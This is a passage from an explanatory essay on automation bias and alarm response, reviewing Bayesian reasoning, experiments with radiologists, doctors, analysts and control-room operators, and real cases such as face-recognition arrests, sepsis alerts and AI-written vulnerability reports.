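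Another of their routes is a change in how much evidence a reader demands. Without software, a cautious radiologist might recall a patient because of a faintly suspicious feature. With it, the same radiologist might wait to see whether the software flags the feature, and let it go if it doesn't. This can be good reasoning, because the lack of a flag is evidence. The system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 10% of real cases and 95% of harmless ones unflagged, so the lack of a flag multiplies the odds of a real case by 10/95, or about 0.105. A feature that a radiologist thought 20% likely to be cancer would fall to 2.6%. But that calculation assumes the software is as good at detecting faint cancers as obvious ones. If it mostly misses the faint ones, the lack of a flag is weak evidence about exactly the features for which the radiologist is relying on it.

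### A mental shortcut or too much trust?

Jovchevski and colleagues sort these ideas into two accounts. In the *cognitive-heuristic account*, which they derive from Mosier and Skitka, people use the machine's output as a shortcut to avoid the work of looking for evidence, even if they don't think the machine is especially good. In the *overtrust account*, which they find in Parasuraman and Manzey, among others, people trust the machine more than its performance warrants.

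The accounts differ on what people will do once they have seen evidence against the machine's answer. People who follow the machine to save the effort of checking should then stop following it, while people who trust it too much may follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak automation bias*, which is following the machine without consulting the evidence, from *strong automation bias*, which is following it despite having attended to the evidence.

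Their main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. Switching improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a good estimate with a bad one 38 times (7% of all estimates). Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

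Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is well calibrated depends on the system's real performance, not on how confident the user feels. They are answering the objection that these experts may have been unsure of themselves, and that it is sensible to defer to a system with a good record when you have little confidence in your own estimate, even if deferring sometimes turns out badly. They give the example of a loan officer who isn't sure that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's training data under-represents such people, so following its "high risk" label because it has usually been right before would be a mistake, however unsure the officer was.

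The loan officer is a good example because he knows of a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The pathologists are a weaker one. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 bad changes as the bias, but anyone who takes advice from an imperfect source will sometimes be worse off. The better evidence is that bad changes outnumbered good ones by 38 to 29, so the pathologists would have done slightly better had they never changed their minds. However, a net loss of nine estimates in 560 is small.

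Evidence conflicts on whether people overtrust machines in particular. Klingbeil and colleagues had people play a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. The doctors' errors seem to reflect a general tendency to trust advice too much more than a particular trust in computers.

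Skitka's group found that when all the relevant data were easy to see, believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer that contradicted the data. When the data took more work to obtain, that belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more. This may reconcile the two accounts, with people taking a shortcut when checking is laborious and over-trusting the machine when checking is easy. If so, making evidence easier to reach would help only with the shortcut.

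### Why a more reliable system may get less checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. People monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied.

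This experiment compared steady and unsteady reliability, though it is often taken to show that people stop checking good machines. A system that always fails at the same rate gives people less reason to keep checking it than one that goes through periods of failing more often. Parasuraman and Riley's review, *Humans and Automation*, treats reliability and consistency as separate influences on monitoring, along with workload and how easily people can see what the automation is doing.

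Higher reliability would plausibly reduce checking because it lowers the expected benefit of a check but not the effort it takes. That benefit is the probability that the system is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the check will reveal the error and by the harm this would prevent.

A more accurate system can therefore leave more errors uncorrected. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and its user catches 80% of them, which leaves 4. An improved version makes only 10 errors, but the user has relaxed and catches half, which leaves 5. Halving a system's errors makes the overall result worse if the share that the user misses more than doubles. It therefore isn't safe to assess the machine's accuracy and the user's vigilance separately, as if neither affected the other.

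However, checking less is complacent only if the system warrants more checking. At a base rate of 1%, the system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 9,415 of 10,000 cases unflagged, and 10 of those are real. Someone who inspected them all would look at about 940 harmless cases for each real one. If each inspection took a minute and never failed, finding one missed case would take nearly 16 hours on average. That may be worthwhile for a missed cancer, but not for a small fraudulent payment.

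Moray made the related complaint, which Alberdi and colleagues endorse, that calling operators "complacent" blames them when the fault often lies in the tool. To justify the term, an experimenter would have to show how much checking was worthwhile and that operators did less. Counting the failures they missed doesn't show this, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some.

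Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias, because evidence that people have no time to look at isn't accessible in any useful sense. This is reasonable for deciding whom to blame, which is part of their aim. But it fits poorly with the 1993 experiment, in which complacency appeared only when people had other things to do. An employer who wants fewer errors needs to count those caused by workload, even if they aren't classed as automation bias.

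### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is now the standard experiment on automation bias with AI. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They used the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

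The table gives the results by experience, with the average time each group had spent reading mammograms. The last column is an average of the two accuracy figures, weighted 28 to 12 to match the mix in the final 40 mammograms.

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
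| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions clearly had a large influence, even on people with more than ten years' experience. It is much less clear how much harm they did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation.

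The lack of an unaided reading is a serious limitation. The 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have assessed 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have managed only 30%, right suggestions added 50 points and wrong ones took away 10. The results would be nearly the same in either case. An unaided reading would also have shown whether the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity, which seems too generous if the question is how much the advice worsened readers' assessments.

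The last column of the table suggests that the radiologists were still using their own judgement, though not very successfully. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 right, or 70%. The less experienced groups did worse than that because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' worry that radiologists who come to trust AI might start following it mindlessly, but these radiologists evidently had not done so.

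The beginners also had reason to trust the system, because they had just watched it get ten out of ten cases right. Their median rating was nine out of ten for its accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. Given those beliefs, deferring made sense. If they made a mistake, it was forming such a high opinion of the system from ten cases that the experimenters had arranged. Real screening software is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and as Sánchez points out, these readings had no consequences for patients.

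In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak spots that bulge from an artery, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read every scan both with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. The AI put at least one false flag on ten of the scans. The set-up encouraged trust in the AI, because the radiologists had first seen five examples of correct flags and were told to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

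False flags strongly influenced the three inexperienced readers. They rated the wrongly flagged places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with AI, up from 9 without it. The three moderately experienced readers rated the places as certainly free of an aneurysm 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The three very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without AI.

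The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. Their hit rate rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though in so small a sample that drop could have been chance. Someone who misses three aneurysms in ten does better by paying more attention to a system that finds them, and the improvement may justify some extra follow-up scans. Their response to the false flags was a bias, but taking flags seriously also helped them find more aneurysms.

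All of the readers got faster with AI, by about 43 seconds a scan on average. They may have checked less, or the marks may just have helped them find where to look. With only three readers at each level, one unusually sceptical expert would have affected the results, so the study is weak evidence that experience protects people. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience protected people only partly, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

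People may also follow up flags for reasons unrelated to trust or effort, so counting accepted flags can overstate how much they trust the machine. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that many of them considered not especially reliable, because using them reduced the professional risk of a decision.

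Every scan in the aneurysm study was flagged, so the study could reveal little about what happens when a system flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked less often and for less time in these cases. This is the most direct evidence for the view that people stop checking, because it includes an unaided comparison and a record of where people looked. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

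### Doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model offers a diagnosis and an argument for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of how doctors respond when the argument is wrong. They published the plan in *Trust or Verify?* and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

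Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Independent doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

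Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, an average loss of 14 points would mean a loss of about 28 points on the cases with errors. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Like the mammography experiment, this trial had no group that worked without advice. The control group received good recommendations, so part of the difference may be help that the other doctors didn't get. Even a doctor who ignored a bad recommendation and worked alone would tend to score lower than one who had a good recommendation. The trial also didn't include doctors who hadn't taken the AI course, so it shows that training didn't make these doctors immune to bad recommendations, but not whether it helped.

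Other experiments have compared performance with wrong machine advice to performance without any advice. In one by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler cases, wrong decision support increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no decision support. The researchers suggested this was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendations were incorrect. It also reports that people defer more as the machine's output gets harder to verify, which fits the shortcut account.

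There is also some evidence of automation bias outside the laboratory, with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. But they rejected about three-quarters of the errors, far more than the beginners in the mammography experiment did.

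### Data scientists who explained away odd results

People who analyse data have more time than a pilot to check a machine's output, and more training in how models go wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. The tools show how much each feature of the data contributes to a model's predictions.

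The researchers had planted faults in the data, which described people's incomes. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average. The resulting plot had a spike at 38, as if people became richer at that age and poorer again a year later. A careful analyst should have suspected the data. Some participants noticed such oddities but thought up reasons for them, or accepted them because the tool displayed them. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

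These participants saw the suspicious pattern but interpreted it to fit their assumption that the tool was working. Urging them to look more carefully might just have led them to a more convincing explanation of the pattern among 38-year-olds. However, the sessions had no comparison group and the tools were fairly new at the time, so they couldn't show whether people would have done better without the tools.

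Kaur and other colleagues tested that in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). In a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners, those who had interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attributed this to *bounded rationality*, in which people settle for an answer that seems good enough when finding the best one would take too much effort. This supports the shortcut account more than the overtrust account, because the tools' main effect seems to have been to make people think they had finished.

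### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. He hadn't committed the theft. As the New York Times reported that June, a face-recognition search had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. The document reporting the match warned that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft.

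The detectives did check the match, but their check was nearly worthless. A face-recognition system searches for people who resemble the person in the picture, so if it finds the wrong man, he will probably look like the right one. Someone comparing him with the same video is likely to make the same mistake. Evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as where he was at the time, could have cleared him.

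Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. After a face-recognition match, the victim had picked an old photograph of her from a line-up. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that its police would not make arrests based only on a match or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

These cases might be exceptional, but police elsewhere have also failed to check matches. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after AI matches without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of the departments had rules requiring such evidence. The report is good evidence that officers often fail to check, but it doesn't show how often the matches were wrong or why the officers didn't check them. They may have trusted the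 software, wanted to save work, or been under pressure to close cases. Some might have made the same arrest if a human informant had given them equally weak evidence.

### A gun alert over a bag of crisps

In October 2025, an AI system monitoring security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a possible gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. The incident seems to show people obeying a machine without checking it.

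The sequence of events suggests that people did check the alert and got the right answer. The BBC reported that human reviewers had found no threat, but that the principal missed this and contacted the school's safety team, who called the police. In a letter to families, the principal said that the school district's security department had quickly reviewed and cancelled the alert. Communication failed, because the people who could summon the police didn't know that the alert was no longer active.

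People also failed to check later on, when nobody looked at the image again and stopped the response before officers confronted the student. But by then the police were acting on a report from the school, not directly on a flag, and guns are dangerous enough that responding quickly to a doubtful report is defensible. Making the reviewers more sceptical of AI would have changed nothing. Automatically sending a cancellation to everyone who had received the alert might have kept the police away.

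## The view that people respond sensibly to alarms that are mostly false

Base-rate neglect and complacency are failings in the person, but in the third explanation the problem lies more with the alarm. If nine in ten alarms are false, someone with other work to do may be using their time well by ignoring most of them.

After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, after the fable in which neighbours stop answering a shepherd boy's false alarms. Many alarm researchers think this is a sensible response from people who have learned how often the alarm is right, although the name suggests a lapse.

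An operator who finds out what came of each alarm can judge how far to trust the next one without knowing the base rate or Bayes' theorem, because the share of past alarms that were real is the PPV. Such an operator could therefore avoid the excessive trust in alarms about rare events that base-rate neglect predicts. This argument depends on feedback, which a guard gets by sending someone to look at every alarm, but which a bank clerk may not get after blocking a payment if the customer never makes contact.

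### Learning how often an alarm is right

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) rewarded people both for doing a tracking task accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At PPVs in between, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so hardly anyone's were close to the average. Manzey and colleagues put the change between a PPV of 0.39, where most responses were still quick, and 0.25, where most were slow. Getty and colleagues judged the strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer.

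Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested people with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of people responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, which psychologists call *probability matching*. Only about 10% answered all the alarms or none of them. People had clearly noticed how often the alarms were real, but matching is a poor way to use that information.

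Trust seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey asked 56 people to practise with an alarm, then estimate its PPV and rate their trust in it. Their estimates predicted how often they later answered alarms (a correlation of 0.65), and trust didn't explain the connection. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were real, which is when it is hardest to predict whether a single alarm is real, but response rates were lowest when one in ten was real. People's estimates were good, though they overestimated the lowest PPVs and underestimated the highest.

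Even with experience, people can keep responding to alarms that carry no information. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that people partly adapted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information people were judging.

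### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer's results also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. *Compliance* is acting on an alert, and *reliance on silence* is taking no action when there is none. A driver can show one without the other, either by braking at every collision warning but still watching the road, or by ignoring the warnings but looking at a phone between them.

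Compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV. When real cases are rare, the PPV can be low and the NPV very high, so it can be reasonable to doubt every alarm and still not check the unflagged cases.

Experiments disagree on whether compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (trusting silence) are independent. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which people monitored a system while doing a tracking task. Some had an aid whose only errors were missed failures, and others had one whose only errors were false alarms. Both aids were right 60% of the time. Misses reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse at tracking than people with no aid. But an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, with aids that were right 67% of the time,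 had found the two effects largely independent.

If false alarms do damage both, that counts against the idea that people respond sensibly. A false alarm is no evidence that the system misses things. It may even suggest that the system misses less, because lowering a system's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. People may be treating each false alarm as a sign of a generally bad system. That is understandable when they have no other way of judging it, since misses are harder to notice.

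In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. When the researchers lowered the alert's threshold, so that it gave four false alerts for every miss instead of one, the pilots complied with it less but tracked better and spotted conflicts more accurately. An alert that rarely misses lets a pilot look away from the traffic display. In that setting, a slower response could also be better because waiting gives the pilot a clearer view of where the other aircraft is going.

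That doesn't mean false alarms are harmless in general, because the pilots in these experiments never had to work with an alert that was wrong nine times in ten. Based on the event counts, the PPV fell only from 78% to 72%, while the NPV rose from 71% to 82%.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues covered that range. They had 256 people work in a simulated control room, where containers of a chemical passed an inspection point every eight to ten seconds. The system showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. It caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Participants could send a container for reworking or let it pass, while also doing sums to order supplies. They gained two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each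 correct order.

Each participant worked with an alarm that had one of five PPVs, from 0.1 to 0.9. In a practice session of 100 containers, a buzzer sounded whenever they made a mistake, and afterwards the researchers showed them the true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. So the experiments tested what people do once they know an alarm's PPV, rather than how quickly they discover it by themselves.

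| Experiment | People | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response at PPV 0.1 | Usual response at PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Could not check | 1 | Ignore | Comply |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Comply |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Comply |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Comply |

In the first experiment, which Wiczorek and Manzey seem to have already reported, people answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. Individuals differed widely at the lower PPVs, although the averages there look like probability matching. Of the 35 people working with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

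The 16 who ignored nearly everything had chosen well. Every error about a container cost the same, and nothing distinguished a real alarm from a false one. Write p for the PPV and q for the share of alarms a person answers, picked at random. They are right when they answer a real alarm or ignore a false one:

share right = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

At a PPV of 0.7, answering every alarm is right 70% of the time. Answering a random 70% of alarms is right only 58% of the time, with 49% from answering real alarms and 9% from ignoring false ones. Answering more alarms raises accuracy when the PPV is above a half and lowers it when the PPV is below a half, so answering a random share of them is never more accurate than the better of answering all or none. At exactly a half, every strategy is right equally often, but ignoring the alarms leaves more time for ordering supplies.

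The people who mixed their responses therefore lost points, and most of them answered more alarms than matching would require. At a PPV of 0.3, they answered 47% of alarms on average, which would make them right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm.

*The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) discusses one possible explanation for matching, that people search for a pattern in a random sequence. Someone who thinks they can tell which alarms will be real has a reason to answer only some of them. Manzey and colleagues suggest instead that people compromised because they were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was on.

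People adapted less well to green lights. When faulty containers were very common, only 41% of green lights were correct, so the best strategy was to rework every container. By the end, only two of the ten people in that group were reworking more than 90% of the containers that got a green light.

#### What happened when people could check

The cry-wolf effect almost vanished in the second experiment, where participants could look at a heat image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm is most uncertain, and to ignore alarms at 0.1. Instead, people checked nearly all the alarms at the low PPVs, and nobody ignored 90% of them. Oddly, this meant people made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 but only 87% at 0.9, where they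 often complied without looking.

Checking could also be excessive. Schuler presents a rule, proposed by Yang, for when it pays. Compared with ignoring an alarm, a check helps only if the alarm is real. Compared with complying, it helps only if the alarm is false. So checking is the best choice when both of these hold:

PPV × (gain from avoiding a miss) > cost of checking

(1 − PPV) × (gain from avoiding a needless action) > cost of checking

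If the two gains are equal and checking reduces either gain by a quarter, people should ignore alarms with PPVs below 0.25, check those between 0.25 and 0.75, and comply with those above 0.75.

At a PPV of 0.1, about 42 of every 100 containers in the plant set off an alarm, and 4 of those were faulty. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them would turn four wrong decisions into right ones, a gain of 16 points. But people working with the three lowest PPVs completed about 14 fewer orders per session than people in the first experiment, and so lost 21 points. By this rough comparison between different groups, checking every alarm lost a few points overall. It would have gained points if the penalty for missing a faulty container had been 3.5 points instead of 2, so the participants' caution would be sensible in most real control rooms.

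In the third experiment, checking took nearly twice as long, but people checked only slightly less often. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Extra work made much more difference in the fourth experiment, where participants also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant. They now ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and usually complied without checking at 0.7. They also relied more on green lights. When 7% of green lights were wrong, people checked about 40% of all green lights in the second experiment but only 9% in the fourth.

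This is good evidence that competing work can lead people both to ignore alarms and to leave them unchecked. Staff who ignore alarms might check nearly every one if they had one task fewer, so an employer could wrongly conclude that they have become careless.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on the system when it raised no alarm. But they varied the PPV by changing how often containers were faulty, so the group with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights. Any loss of confidence caused by the false alarms would have been hard to see.

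Other research has found broadly similar results. Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. As the PPV rose, people checked less and complied more often without checking. Above a PPV of about 70%, they were more likely to comply blindly than to check. However, the checking rates for alarms came from only three of the articles, and when people should stop checking depends on the consequences of errors in each task. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 students flew a simulated drone while looking for threats. With practice, their behaviour moved towards the best strategy, and they gave up some accuracy at spotting threats to keep the drone on target better.

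### When ignoring alarms is a disaster

In the simulated plant, missing a faulty container was no worse than reworking a good one. Most alarms exist because a miss is much worse than a needless response. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring every alarm is right 90% of the time, but if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, ignoring every alarm does more than twice as much harm as answering them all.

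Operators may also weigh false alarms and misses differently from the people they protect. Every false alarm takes up the operator's time and interrupts their work, while a miss usually harms someone else. Ignoring alarms can therefore suit the operator even when it is a terrible policy.

In 2013, hackers stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that security software had flagged the hackers' program, and that a monitoring team in Bangalore had passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target said that its staff had looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. They were wrong in hindsight, but whether the decision was unreasonable depends on how many similar alerts the team received, how many were real and how long each took to investigate.

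Manzey and colleagues accept that the cry-wolf effect can be rational for the operator but bad for safety. Where a missed event could do serious harm and operators can't check whether an alarm is real, they recommend requiring a response to every alarm. Airlines already do this with the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision with another aircraft. Where more than half of alarms are real, they suggest automating the response, since people comply with nearly every alarm anyway. Automation needs some care, because a needless emergency shutdown may do much more damage than a needless click. Some designers instead use graded alarms, which show how likely an alarm is to be real.

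### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat quickly with antibiotics. The American health-records company Epic sells hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but identified only 843 of the sepsis cases, a hit rate of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

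The alerts were even less useful than the 12% suggests. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis that clinicians had failed to treat with antibiotics in time. The other correct alerts were for sepsis that doctors had already acted on. A doctor would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late, so a busy doctor might understandably stop looking. But Wong and colleagues measured the model's performance, not how doctors responded to it, so their study can't show that doctors who ignored it were right.

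There is some evidence that responding was worthwhile. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested an alert based on Epic's model in a Cleveland emergency department. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Among the 598 patients analysed, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. So an alarm that had performed poorly elsewhere helped when staff were available to act on it.

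The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the data it used and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. A model trained separately at each hospital could work well at one and poorly at another, so the Michigan figures no longer show how well a particular hospital's version works, and a good result from another hospital wouldn't either.

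In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues used older Michigan data to examine the timing of the original model's predictions. The model did about as well as chance when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from information that doctors generated when they were already worried, such as test orders. Such an alert can be safe to ignore even if its PPV is respectable.

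Clinicians responded better to a better system, an alert called TREWS that Johns Hopkins researchers had developed. Katharine Henry and colleagues studied it in five hospitals, where it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. As in the simulated plant, people who could check the alerts kept checking them, although most didn't lead to a diagnosis. In a companion study, patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned which patients' alerts would be answered quickly, and clinicians may be slower to recognise sepsis in patients with more complicated illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway.

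The comparison between hospitals supports the view that people ignore alerts because the alerts are bad, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the PPV. TREWS also had a page where clinicians could review the reasons for an alert and record their decision, and the hospitals had put work into getting staff to use it.

### Intrusion alarms and AI-written bug reports

Computer security has an even lower base rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Even if a detector catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 gives about 1,000 false alarms a day and a PPV of 2%. The false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000 for the PPV to reach 66%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than a failure to recognise attacks, limited these systems.

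Security analysts still complain about false alarms. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed security operations centre staff for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms these analysts dismissed were technically correct. The system had detected what its rule described, such as an unusual login, but the event had an innocent explanation that only someone who knew the organisation would recognise. Dismissing such an alarm can be good judgement, but a log of dismissed alerts would look the same if the analyst had stopped caring.

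The maintainers of open-source software have recently had a similar problem with reports written by AI. Like an alert, a vulnerability report flags a possible security flaw that a person has to check. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025, he wrote that about 20% of the year's reports appeared to be worthless AI output, and that only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. At those rates, finding one real vulnerability took between 30 and 240 hours of work, much of it by volunteers.

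The team kept checking reports, which makes sense when a missed flaw could affect so many devices. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying rewards for them, to remove the incentive to send in rubbish. If Stenberg's 20% figure is right, most of the bad reports were probably not obviously AI-written, so AI was only part of the problem.

AI was also producing good reports. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led the developers to make about 50 fixes. Stenberg, who had complained about AI reports for well over a year, praised the findings. By April 2026, he was saying that reports were still flooding in but many were now really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, described the same change. The kernel's list had gone from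 two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope.

These maintainers seem to have revised their opinions as the reports improved, much as the alarm researchers would predict. If they had a fixed prejudice against AI, they would have kept dismissing the reports, and if they deferred to it, they would have complained less about the early ones. But these are the maintainers' own accounts, and nobody has counted how many valid reports they rejected. Their experience also shows that people can be too busy to answer every alert even when the PPV is high. Someone who gets ten correct reports a day and has time for five must leave the other five unanswered.

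## The view that people misweigh the machine's evidence against their own

The fourth explanation is that people who check a flag are bad at combining the machine's evidence with their own. They often give a good system too little weight, whereas people who neglect base rates or stop checking accept too many of its flags. They also count the same information twice. When the flag and their own impression both come from the same feature of an image, they treat the flag as confirmation of what they saw.

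### When a second look adds nothing

When the example system, with its 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, flags a scan, the odds of a tumour rise by a factor of 18. Suppose a radiologist then finds the scan suspicious, and that scans with a tumour give her this impression six times as often as scans without one. If her impression is independent of the flag, she should multiply by both factors. At a base rate of 1%, the odds become

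(1/99) × 18 × 6 = 108/99

which is a probability of 52%.

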